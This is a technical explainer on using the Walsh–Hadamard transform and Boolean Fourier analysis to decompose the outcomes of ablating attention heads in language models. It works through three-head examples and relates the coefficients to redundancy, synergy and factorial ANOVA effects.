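# Walsh–Hadamard and Boolean Fourier Spectra of Ablation Outcomes

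## What is an ablation pattern, and why is ablating one part at a time not enough?

The Walsh–Hadamard transform is a method for analysing functions whose inputs are all on/off switches. In research on neural networks, the switches are parts of the network. Researchers ablate some of the parts, which means removing their contribution while the network runs, and measure what the network then does. Repeating this for every choice of parts gives a function from on/off settings to outcomes. The transform splits this function into the effects of single parts and the interactions among several parts, much as the ordinary Fourier transform splits a sound wave into pure tones. The resulting list of effects is the function's spectrum.

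The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its output. A standard experiment is to ablate one part of the network at a time and rank the parts by how much damage each removal does. This ranking can be badly wrong, because the effect of removing one part often depends on which other parts are still there.

### Heads, MLP layers and ablation

Most current language models are transformers, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers of the network. Each component computes something from the current stream and adds the result back. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream as an exact sum of a vector for the token, a vector for its position in the text, and whatever the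 earlier components have added.

The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the tokens so far and adding a weighted mixture of their information to the stream at the current token. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of many small units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research relies on, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, an experimenter can disable one head and leave the others in its layer working because the heads of one layer compute independently of each other. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and turns the logits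 into probabilities.

To ablate a head, the experimenter runs the model on a text (a forward pass) but replaces the head's output with zeros, or with its average output over many texts, before it enters the stream. The choice of replacement affects the results. The weights do not change, and all later components compute their outputs from the altered stream. MLP layers can be ablated in the same way. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) zeroed heads and MLP layers together in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the twenty components that scored best individually reduced accuracy on a five-way multiple-choice test of medical terms from 76% to 20%, the level expected from random guessing.

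The experimenter measures a single number, and three choices are common. The first is the logit difference, which is the logit of a right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which two people are named and one then gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The second choice is the log-probability of the correct token. Wang's study of the communication map uses it to measure copying, by showing the model a random sequence twice and measuring how much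 better it predicts the tokens the second time. The third and coarsest is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly.

### One outcome for every pattern

Suppose an experimenter chooses n parts of a network to study and leaves everything else running. An ablation pattern, or mask, records which of the n parts are on and which are off. The kept set, S, is the set of parts that stay on. The outcome function f gives the number f(S) that the experimenter measures when exactly the parts in S are on, usually averaged over many texts. When S contains all n parts, f(S) describes the intact network, and when S is empty, all n parts are off.

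Each part is either on or off, so n parts have 2^n possible patterns. With three parts, the eight patterns can be placed at the corners of a cube. Each direction of the cube corresponds to one part, and moving along an edge in that direction switches the part on or off. The same picture extends to n dimensions, and mathematicians call the set of all 2^n patterns the Boolean cube. The circuit that Wang, Variengien and their coauthors proposed for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads, which give about 67 million patterns. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10^43.

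With three heads, A, B and C, the cube has only eight ablation patterns, so we can list them all. In this example, the outcome is a logit difference. Turning on either A or B adds 4 units, but turning on the other as well adds nothing more. Head C adds 1 unit whether or not A and B are on.

| Heads kept (S) | Heads ablated | Outcome f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0 |
| A | B, C | 4 |
| B | A, C | 4 |
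| A, B | C | 4 |
| C | A, B | 1 |
| A, C | B | 5 |
| B, C | A | 5 |
| A, B, C | none | 5 |

The intact network has an outcome of 5. Ablating only head A or only head B leaves the outcome at 5, and ablating only head C lowers it to 4. Ablating A and B together lowers it to 1, so these two heads matter even though ablating either one alone has no effect. The losses from the three single ablations add up to 1, but ablating all three heads together lowers the outcome by 5.

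Starting from the empty pattern and switching on each head alone overestimates the combined effect instead of underestimating it. A yields 4, B yields 4 and C yields 1, which adds up to 9, but the three heads together yield only 5.

Four of the cube's edges correspond to switching on head A. Doing so adds 4 when B is off and 0 when B is on, whether or not C is on, so no single number describes A's effect. Ablating one part at a time measures only one edge per part, the one that ends at the intact corner, and tests only n + 1 of the 2^n corners.

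### Heads that cover for each other

Real networks contain heads like A and B. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small 51-million-parameter transformer on children's stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to recall later in the text. In one training run, four of the 16 first-layer heads attended strongly to the place where the code word had appeared. Xu zeroed these four heads individually and together, and measured the share of 2,000 recall questions the model still answered correctly.

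| Heads set to zero in the first layer | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.843 | – |
| head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| four other heads (0, 1, 5 and 7) | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| all 16 heads | 0.129 | 0.714 |

The four separate drops add up to 0.366, but the joint drop is 0.692, nearly twice as much. Head 3 looks dispensable when zeroed alone. The control with four other heads rules out the possibility that zeroing any four heads in the layer would have the same effect, and zeroing the whole layer lowers accuracy barely more than zeroing these four. These results come from one run of a small model. Accuracy also somewhat exaggerates the effect, since zeroing a head can weaken the right answer without changing which answer scores highest.

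*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows that last point in vision-language models, using images that conflict with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, a group of 21 heads pushed the model towards the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the model's answer, no single-head ablation changed it, though single ablations narrowed the learned answer's margin. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Heads evidently cover for each other much more in some models than in others.

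The best-known case comes from the Mary-and-John task. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, and called them Name Mover Heads. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little to the output in the intact model, now supplied the name. The researchers selected the eight with the strongest direct influence after the ablation and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network learns to work without them, but they did not test this. The model could also do the task after losing any one MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the layers after the first at once.

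Ablating a group of heads instead of a single head is not enough if the group leaves out their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated the name movers and their backups together, eleven heads in all, and the logit difference fell by 1.30 from an intact value of 2.57. The losses from ablating the eleven heads one at a time added up to 0.67. The joint loss was also 4.6 times the loss from ablating the name movers alone. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint loss roughly matched the sum of the single-head losses, which suggests that most heads do not cover for each other on this task and that the strong dependence is within a particular group.

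Earlier research traced GPT-2 small's ability to copy repeated text to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Wang's communication map points to a larger group of heads. Ablating the model's five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the copying ability, while ablating a community of 30 heads that included those five destroyed 94.7%. Ablating random sets of 30 heads, spread over the same layers, destroyed a median of 1.9%. For most of the other 25 heads in the community, ablating the head alone has almost no effect.

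### Redundancy and synergy

Two parts are redundant when together they contribute less than the sum of their separate contributions, and synergistic when they contribute more. In the example above, A and B each contribute 4 alone, but together they contribute 4 rather than 8, so they are redundant. Head C always contributes 1, so it is neither redundant nor synergistic with them.

Synergy arises when one part needs the output of another. Induction heads are a natural candidate because they rely on earlier heads that mark each token with the identity of the token before it. Without those marks, induction heads have nothing to match. If two heads contribute 4 units together but nothing alone, ablating either one or both loses 4 units. Adding the two separate losses gives 8, twice the loss from ablating both.

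This makes the terms easy to mix up, since losses and contributions point in opposite directions. For two parts, with everything else held fixed, the joint contribution minus the two separate contributions is

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none).

The joint loss minus the two separate losses is the same quantity with its sign reversed. Ablating redundant parts together therefore does more damage than the sum of their separate losses, and ablating synergistic parts together does less. Some papers use the words the other way round. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies particle-collision data and found two heads whose joint ablation caused a loss of 0.732, while their separate losses added up to 2.244. The paper calls the pair redundant because the joint loss is smaller than the sum. Under the definition in terms of contributions,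 this is strong synergy. The separate losses add up to more than twice the joint loss, so ablating at least one of the heads alone did more harm than ablating both. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) also uses "redundancy" for heads and MLP neurons in a medical language model whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

With three or more parts, the classification can depend on which pattern one starts from. Suppose a network succeeds whenever at least two of its three heads are on. Ablating any one head from the intact network does no harm, so the heads look redundant. With only one head on, the network fails, just as it does with none, so the heads look synergistic. Both descriptions are correct, the first near the intact network and the second near the fully ablated one. Xu's four heads have 16 patterns, and the table gives outcomes for six: all on, all off,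 and each head off in turn. It shows that the heads can partly replace each other near the intact model, but it has no outcomes for patterns with only one or two heads on.

Measuring pairs as well as single heads helps, but it can still miss effects that depend on three or more parts. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) divided the heads at the end of the Mary-and-John circuit into name movers, backups, and heads that work against the correct name. It found an effect of 0.319 logits that depended on all three groups at once, beyond the effects of each group and each pair of groups. Testing only a handful of patterns is also risky, because they may not be typical. Wang, Variengien and their coauthors checked their 26-head circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the outcomes. The outcomes agreed well for random sets of heads and for whole classes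 of heads. But a search that chose heads one by one to maximise the disagreement found sets where the outcomes differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

Even when it is feasible to measure all 2^n outcomes, a table that long is hard to interpret. In the three-head example, it is more useful to know that A and B each matter, that they overlap, and that C acts on its own. The question is how to turn the full table into effects like these, one for each part and each combination of parts, without losing information.

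## How is the Fourier spectrum of ablation outcomes computed and read?

The Walsh–Hadamard transform turns the table of 2^n outcomes into 2^n coefficients, one for each set of parts. Each coefficient is a signed average, calculated by adding some of the outcomes, subtracting the rest, and dividing by 2^n. Coefficients differ only in which outcomes are subtracted, and this determines what each one measures. For example, one choice of signs isolates the effect of head A, and another the overlap between A and B.

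In 1923, Joseph Walsh introduced the functions that supply these signs. O'Donnell (2021) develops their theory in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, whose definitions apply unchanged to ablation outcomes.

### Parity functions

The parity function of a set of parts T is (−1)^|S∩T|, where |S∩T| is the number of parts in T that the pattern S keeps. It is +1 if that number is even and −1 if odd. For T = {A}, it is +1 when A is off and −1 when A is on. For T = {A, B}, it is +1 when both heads are on or both are off, and −1 when exactly one is on. For the empty set, it is always +1.

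With three heads there are eight parity functions. The table leaves out the constant one.

| Heads kept (S) | f(S) | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| A | 4 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| B | 4 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| A, B | 4 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| C | 1 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| A, C | 5 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
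| B, C | 5 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| A, B, C | 5 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

Each column has four plus signs and four minus signs. Flipping the switch of one chosen part in T changes the count |S∩T| by one and reverses the sign, so the patterns form pairs with opposite signs. A parity function therefore averages 0 over all patterns, unless T is empty, in which case it averages 1.

Multiplying columns A and AB entry by entry gives column B, because the sign contributed by A appears twice and cancels. In general, the product of the parity functions of T and U is the parity function of the parts that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If T and U differ, there is at least one such part, so the product averages to 0. If they are the same set, the product is 1 everywhere. The parity functions are therefore orthonormal, which O'Donnell calls the crucial fact behind the whole field.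 Since there are 2^n parity functions and an outcome function has 2^n values, every outcome function, for any network and any measurement, is a weighted sum of parity functions in exactly one way.

Orthogonality requires every pattern to count equally. Suppose instead that each part stays on with probability q, independently of the others. The parity function of A averages (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, which is 0 only when q = 1/2. If q = 0.9, the average is −0.8, and the product of the A and B columns averages 0.64 instead of 0.

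### From outcomes to coefficients and back

The Fourier coefficient of T is the average of the outcomes times the parity function of T:

F(T) = 2^−n Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

The sum runs over all 2^n patterns S. With the outcomes in the order of the table, the example gives:

- F(∅) = (0 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 8 = 3.5
- F(A) = (0 − 4 + 4 − 4 + 1 − 5 + 5 − 5) / 8 = −1
- F(B) = (0 + 4 − 4 − 4 + 1 + 5 − 5 − 5) / 8 = −1
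- F(C) = (0 + 4 + 4 + 4 − 1 − 5 − 5 − 5) / 8 = −0.5
- F(AB) = (0 − 4 − 4 + 4 + 1 − 5 − 5 + 5) / 8 = −1
- F(AC) = F(BC) = F(ABC) = 0

The inverse transform recovers the outcomes from the coefficients:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

We can check the equation by substituting the definition of F(T) into the right-hand side. Each outcome f(R) then has the weight 2^−n Σ_T (−1)^(|S∩T| + |R∩T|). If R = S, every term is +1 and the weight is 1. If R and S differ in some part, adding that part to T or removing it flips the term's sign, so the terms cancel in pairs, the weight is 0, and the right-hand side equals f(S).

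For the intact network, S contains all three heads, so single-head coefficients enter with a minus sign and pair coefficients with a plus sign:

f(ABC) = 3.5 − (−1) − (−1) − (−0.5) + (−1) = 5

With all heads off, every sign is plus, and the coefficients add up to 3.5 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 0, which matches f(∅), the outcome with every part off. f(∅) is easy to confuse with F(∅), the average outcome over all patterns, which is 3.5 here.

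*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this pair of formulas to large language models. In most of its experiments the switches are words or other pieces of the input, which are kept or masked, but in one experiment the switches are attention heads.

### What the signs and sizes mean

Half of all patterns ablate A and half keep it. F(A) is the average outcome when A is ablated minus the average when it is kept, divided by 2. In the example these averages are 2.5 and 4.5, so F(A) = (2.5 − 4.5) / 2 = −1. The coefficient for a single part is therefore negative if the part raises the outcome on average and positive if it lowers it.

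The average gain from switching A on, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, is −2F(A) = 2. This is the mean over the four edges of the cube that switch A on, where the gains are 4, 4, 0 and 0. For C it is −2 × (−0.5) = 1, which is also the gain on each of its four edges. The interaction coefficients are needed to distinguish a steady gain like C's from an average of very different gains like A's, because the coefficients of single parts give only the average.

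For a pair, 4F(AB) is the earlier measure of redundancy and synergy, f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none), averaged over all settings of the other parts. With C off, the measure is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, and with C on, it is 5 − 5 − 5 + 1 = −4. The average is −4, so F(AB) = −1. On average, two parts are redundant if their pair coefficient is negative and synergistic if it is positive.

The coefficients also explain why ablating A alone does no harm to the intact network. The gain from switching A on is −2F(A) + 2F(AB) = 2 − 2 = 0 when B is on and −2F(A) − 2F(AB) = 2 + 2 = 4 when B is off. Head A's average effect is therefore 2, but its overlap with B cancels that effect when B is on, as it is when only A is ablated. C has no interaction with either head, so F(AC) and F(BC) are 0.

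For a set T of any size, the average interaction is (−2)^|T| F(T), so the sign of the factor multiplying F(T) alternates with the number of parts. A conversion table in Butler and colleagues' appendix gives the Banzhaf interaction of any set as −2F(T), which matches the usual definition only for single parts. For A and B, that formula would give +2 instead of −4, making a redundant pair look synergistic.

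A pair coefficient can be zero even when the two heads interact. The earlier three-head network succeeds (outcome 1) when at least two heads are on and otherwise fails (outcome 0). The interaction between any two heads is +1 with the third head off and −1 with it on. These average to 0, so all three pair coefficients are zero. The three-way coefficient, F(ABC) = 0.25, reflects how each pair's interaction depends on the third head. O'Donnell uses the same majority function as a running example, with outcomes of ±1 instead of 0 and 1, and its pair coefficients are also zero.

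Geneticists know this problem well because they use the same transform to study how mutations combine. *Walsh coefficients and circuits for several alleles* (2024) describes three mutations whose effects on fitness add up, except that one pair is slightly fitter than expected and all three together are slightly less fit. The coefficient for that pair is zero because the deviations cancel, and the interaction shows up only at third order.

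Partial cancellation is harder to notice than a zero. *The context-dependence of mutations* (2015) analyzes measurements on a protein domain and the molecule it binds, with three positions that can mutate. Two of the mutations were coupled, but the third nearly removed the coupling, which reduced the size of the averaged pair effect to −1.5 kcal/mol. A modest pair coefficient can thus come from a weak interaction that is always present or a strong one that is present half the time. The higher-order coefficients are needed to distinguish these cases.

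### Other sign and scale conventions

Many texts replace the on/off switches with variables x that take the values +1 and −1. If x = +1 for a kept part and −1 for an ablated part, the coefficient of the product of the x's in T is (−1)^|T| F(T). Coefficients of odd-sized sets change sign and the others stay the same. The example becomes

f = 3.5 + x_A + x_B + 0.5x_C − x_A x_B

In this form, a helpful head has a positive coefficient. The redundancy between A and B remains negative.

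The same change of sign occurs when S stands for the parts removed instead of the parts kept. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of *ProxySPEX*, defines S as the set of masked words, but its description of the corresponding binary string uses 0 for a masked word, which is the opposite convention. Readers comparing published spectra can check the sign convention by looking at the coefficient of a part that clearly helps the model.

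The scale also varies. *Walsh coefficients and circuits for several alleles* does not divide by 2^n, so its order-zero coefficient is the sum of all outcomes, which would be 28 in the example. De Wolf (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube*, mentions dividing by the square root of 2^n, which makes the transform its own inverse. Ratios between coefficients are the same in every version.

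### Variance and spectral energy

Because the parity functions are orthonormal, the squared coefficients add up to the average squared outcome. To derive this, write f(S)² as the inverse formula multiplied by itself. The result is a double sum of terms F(T)F(U), each multiplied by the parity functions of T and U. When these are averaged over all patterns, every term with T ≠ U drops out, and only the squares remain:

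2^−n Σ_S f(S)² = Σ_T F(T)²

This is Parseval's identity. In the example, the left side is (0 + 16 + 16 + 16 + 1 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 8 = 15.5, and the right side is 12.25 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 15.5.

The variance of the outcomes is the average square minus the square of the average. Since the average is F(∅), subtracting its square removes one term from the right side and leaves

Var(f) = Σ_{T≠∅} F(T)²

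Every non-empty set of parts thus accounts for a definite share of the variance, and the shares add up to 100%.

| Set T | F(T) | F(T)² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 31% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 31% |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 8% |
| AB | −1 | 1 | 31% |
| AC, BC, ABC | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 3.25 | 100% (before rounding) |

These shares also have a geometric interpretation. The outcomes and each parity function are lists of 2^n numbers, so they can be treated as vectors in 2^n dimensions. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), which applies this expansion to neural networks, describes a Fourier coefficient as a scaled cosine of the angle between the outcome vector and a parity vector. Subtracting the mean outcome first turns the cosine into the correlation between the two, which equals F(T) divided by the standard deviation of f. For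 AB the correlation is −1/1.80 = −0.55, and its square is the 31% share in the table.

The energy at degree k, which O'Donnell calls the Fourier weight at degree k, is the sum of F(T)² over all sets T of k parts. In the example, the energy is 2.25 at degree 1, 1 at degree 2 and 0 at degree 3, so single-head effects account for 69% of the variance and pairs for the other 31%. In their study of attention heads, Butler and colleagues instead divide the energy into interactions within a layer and interactions across layers.

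These shares determine how accurate a simplified description can be. Suppose a researcher keeps only F(∅) and the three single-head coefficients. This additive approximation reproduces 69% of the variance (its faithfulness R²), and no other additive approximation reproduces more. The missing AB term is +1 or −1 at every corner, so each prediction is off by exactly 1. The approximation gives 6 instead of 5 for the intact network and 1 instead of 0 for the fully ablated one.

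The variance shares and R² describe ablation patterns drawn at random, with about half the parts off, so they do not rank parts by the damage from ablating each one alone. Heads A and B each have four times the variance share of C, but C is the only one of the three whose removal from the intact network lowers the outcome.

Measurement error also affects the spectrum. De Wolf notes that if the outcomes are random values of ±1, every coefficient is typically about 1/√(2^n) in size, or 0.18 for five parts. Noise therefore spreads evenly over the sets. With five parts, 20 of the 31 non-empty sets contain two or three parts, so pure noise would put about 65% of its variance at degrees 2 and 3. High energy at those degrees is evidence of interactions only if it exceeds what the noise would produce. Repeating the measurements on fresh texts gives an estimate of the noise level.

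### The fast transform

Computing each coefficient separately from the formula takes about 2^n operations per coefficient, or 2^(2n) in all. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which O'Donnell credits to Lechner (1963), takes only n·2^n additions and subtractions. It processes one part at a time. For each pair of entries that differ only in that part, it replaces the "off" entry with their sum and the "on" entry with off minus on.

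Three heads take three passes. The rows below follow the same order as before.

| Row | Outcome | After pass for A | After pass for B | After pass for C | Divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 3.5 |
| A | 4 | −4 | −4 | −8 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | −4 | −8 | −1 |
| AB | 4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 16 | −4 | −0.5 |
| AC | 5 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| BC | 5 | 10 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
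| ABC | 5 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The pass for A takes the sum and difference of neighbouring rows. The outcomes 0 and 4 in the top two rows give 0 + 4 = 4 and 0 − 4 = −4, and the next two rows give 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 − 4 = 0. The −4 and the 0 show that A changes the outcome when B is off but not when B is on. The pass for B combines rows two apart, such as "none" with B and A with AB. It replaces the −4 and 0 in rows A and AB with their sum, −4, and their difference, also −4. The sum is used to compute the average effect of A, and the difference is used to compute its interaction with B. The pass for C combines rows four apart, and the differences in rows AC, BC and ABC are all zero because C has no interactions. Dividing by 8 gives the Fourier coefficients.

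Each pass takes eight additions or subtractions, so the total is 24, compared with 64 for the direct method. For 20 parts, the fast transform takes about 21 million operations and the direct method about 1.1 trillion. Running the same three passes on the finished coefficients, without the division, restores the original outcomes.

### How many parts can be measured exhaustively?

The main obstacle is usually running the network rather than doing the arithmetic. Each of the 2^n outcomes requires a separate run, usually on many texts, so each added part doubles the number of runs.

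Measuring every ablation pattern is easy with five parts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and comparing dates. For each selected set of five heads, Quirke zeroed all 31 non-empty subsets and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Together with the intact model, that makes 2^5 = 32 patterns, enough to compute the full spectrum. Quirke reported other summaries, including the effect of each head alone and the departures from additivity. A single head dominated on arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, while in Llama-3-8B the effect on questions about digits came from all five heads together.

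Even a complete table covers only the parts chosen for it. Quirke ranked heads by how much ablating each one alone damaged the task, minus how much it damaged other tasks. Heads like A and B in the example, which cause no damage when ablated alone, would score zero and could be left out of the five. They would then stay on in all 32 patterns and might compensate for the heads that are off.

Twenty parts have 2^20 patterns, or about a million, so measuring them all at one per second would take 12 days. At the same speed, the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task would take just over two years, and 30 parts would take 34 years. Kang and colleagues put the limit of earlier methods for computing interactions at around 20 inputs.

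Butler and colleagues' experiment on attention heads covers three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, or 96 heads. These heads have 2^96 possible ablation patterns, about 8 × 10^28. Measuring them all at a billion patterns per second would take 2.5 trillion years, so any spectrum for a group this size has to be an estimate from a tiny fraction of the patterns.

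## Why are the Fourier coefficients the same as ANOVA effects?

Measuring a network under every ablation pattern is a two-level factorial experiment, a design that agricultural researchers developed in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1927–28, researchers at Woburn in England tested two levels each of nitrogen, potash and phosphate in all eight combinations, and repeated every combination four times. The three-head example has the same design, with heads instead of fertilisers and a logit difference instead of a crop.

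Ronald Fisher explained the reasoning behind factorial experiments in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). Yates (1937), in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, described how to lay them out and analyse them. Yates defined a factorial experiment as one that includes all combinations of several sets of treatments, or factors. It measures the response to each factor and how changing one factor alters the response to the others. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, treated the general case of k factors with two versions each, such as presence and absence, and pictured the runs as the corners of a cube. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, use the term "factorial ablation" for switching four additions to a coding agent on and off.

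Statisticians study these experiments with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in outcomes among the factors and their interactions. When the factors are on/off and all patterns are weighted equally, the ANOVA effects equal the Fourier coefficients up to a fixed sign and scale.

### Main effects and interactions as contrasts

A contrast is a weighted sum of outcomes whose weights add up to zero. The main effect of head A is a contrast: the average outcome with A on minus the average with A off. This is also called the Banzhaf value, and for A it is 2. The AB interaction is half the difference between A's effect with B on and A's effect with B off, which is (0 − 4) / 2 = −2.

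Box and Hunter calculate every effect by the same recipe. Let x be +1 for a factor that is on and −1 for one that is off. For each pattern, multiply the x's of the factors in T, then multiply the result by the outcome. Add these products over all patterns and divide by half the number of patterns:

Effect(T) = (2 / 2^n) Σ_S f(S) Π_{i∈T} x_i

Half of the signs are positive and half negative, so dividing by 2^n / 2 gives a difference between two averages. Since the product of the x's is the parity function of T times (−1)^|T|,

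Effect(T) = 2(−1)^|T| F(T)

For A this gives −2F(A) = 2, and for A and B together it gives 2F(AB) = −2, as before.

Box and Hunter's example has the outcomes 2, 10, 8, 12, 6, 8, 6 and 4, in the same order of patterns as the three-head tables. Factor 1 has the largest main effect, 3. Switching it on raises the outcome by 8, 4 or 2, depending on the other two factors, but lowers it by 2 when both of them are on. Its interactions with factors 2 and 3, which are −2 and −3, account for these differences.

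### Yates's algorithm

Statisticians in the 1930s calculated all these contrasts by hand, and Yates's algorithm made this much quicker. They listed the outcomes with the first factor alternating between off and on every row, the second every two rows, and so on. They then added the entries in pairs from the top and wrote the sums in the upper half of a new column. In the lower half, they wrote the differences, subtracting the first entry of each pair from the second. With n factors, they did this n times, each time using the column they had just written.

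| Row | Outcome | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 12 | 28 | mean 3.5 |
| A | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 | effect 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 | effect 2 |
| AB | 4 | 10 | 4 | −8 | effect −2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | effect 1 |
| AC | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | effect 0 |
| BC | 5 | 4 | −4 | 0 | effect 0 |
| ABC | 5 | 0 | −4 | 0 | effect 0 |

The last step of Yates's method divides the top entry by 8 to get the mean and the others by 4 to get the effects. Before division, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform gave 28, −8, −8, −8, −4, 0, 0, 0. These entries have the same sizes as Yates's undivided entries. The signs differ only for sets with an odd number of heads, because Yates subtracts "off" from "on" and the Fourier convention subtracts "on" from "off".

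*Trimmed Moebius Inversion and Graphs of Bounded Degree* (2008) gives a general algorithm that covers both versions. Each pass handles one factor and replaces every off/on pair of entries with two weighted sums. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1) produce Yates's effects, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce the Walsh–Hadamard transform.

Yates's method is thus older than Lechner's 1963 version of the fast transform. Rockmore's *The FFT* (1999) describes Yates's method as an efficient way to compute both the Hadamard and Walsh transforms and the ANOVA of a two-level factorial design. The method also influenced the fast Fourier transform used in signal processing. Cooley and Tukey made that transform famous with *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series* (1965), which begins by crediting Yates's method for factorial interactions and I. J. Good's generalisation of it.

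### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The calculation above shows that the two sets of formulas match, and a more general definition of ANOVA explains why. Wassily Hoeffding introduced this definition in 1948. It applies to any finite-variance function of independent random inputs, including inputs with many possible values, and is commonly called the Hoeffding decomposition or functional ANOVA.

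The decomposition writes f as a sum of components, one for each set of inputs. For a set T, let M_T(S) be the conditional mean of f, which means the average outcome when the inputs in T have the values they have in S and all other inputs vary at random. The component for the empty set is the overall mean. Every other component is the conditional mean minus all the lower components:

f_T(S) = M_T(S) − Σ_{U⊊T} f_U(S)

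The sum runs over all subsets U of T except T itself. Subtracting it leaves the part of the outcome that depends jointly on the inputs in T and that cannot be attributed to any smaller subset of them.

Every component except the overall mean averages to zero over each of its own inputs. Averaging M_T over an input i in T gives the conditional mean for T without i, which equals the sum of the components for all subsets of T that leave out i. The components that contain i must therefore sum to zero after averaging over i. If each of the smaller ones averages to zero individually, f_T must too, so the claim follows by induction from single inputs.

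The components are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. If T and U are different sets, some input belongs to one but not the other. Suppose it belongs to T. Averaging over that input turns f_T into zero and leaves f_U unchanged, so the product averages to zero. This argument requires the inputs to be independent, so that we can average over one without changing the distribution of the others.

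### Why each component is a Fourier term

Now let the inputs be n independent on/off switches, each on with probability 1/2, so that all 2^n patterns are equally likely. The claim is that

f_T(S) = F(T) (−1)^|S∩T|

Start from the inverse transform, which writes the outcome f(S) as the sum of F(U)(−1)^|S∩U| over all sets U. To find the conditional mean M_T, hold the parts in T fixed and average over the others. If U contains a part outside T, the term averages to zero because switching that part reverses the term's sign. If U lies entirely inside T, nothing in its parity function varies, so the term stays as it is. Hence

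M_T(S) = Σ_{U⊆T} F(U) (−1)^|S∩U|

For the empty set, the component is F(∅), the overall mean, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds for all proper subsets of T. Subtracting their components from M_T leaves only the term for T, which is F(T)(−1)^|S∩T|. By induction, the claim holds for every set.

The three-head example confirms this for A and B. The conditional means in the table average over head C.

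| A | B | Conditional mean | minus mean | minus A's component | minus B's component | AB component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.5 | −3.5 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| on | off | 4.5 | −3.5 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| off | on | 4.5 | −3.5 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| on | on | 4.5 | −3.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is F(AB) = −1 times the parity function of A and B, as the formula requires.

An ANOVA component is a function of the ablation pattern, while an effect is a single number, but when each part has only two levels, one number determines the whole component. A component for one part must average to zero over "on" and "off", so its two values are opposites. A component for a larger set must average to zero over each part in the set with the others held fixed, so switching any one part reverses its sign. The only functions of the set that do this are multiples of its parity function.

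### Variance components and Sobol indices

For each nonempty set T, the squared Fourier coefficient F(T)² is therefore the variance of the ANOVA component for T, and these variances add up to the variance of f.

An ANOVA table usually lists sums of squares instead of variances. With N runs spread evenly over the patterns, the sum of squares for T is N·F(T)². For the eight outcomes in the example, the sums of squares are 8 for A, 8 for B, 2 for C and 8 for AB. They add up to 26, which is 8 times the variance of 3.25.

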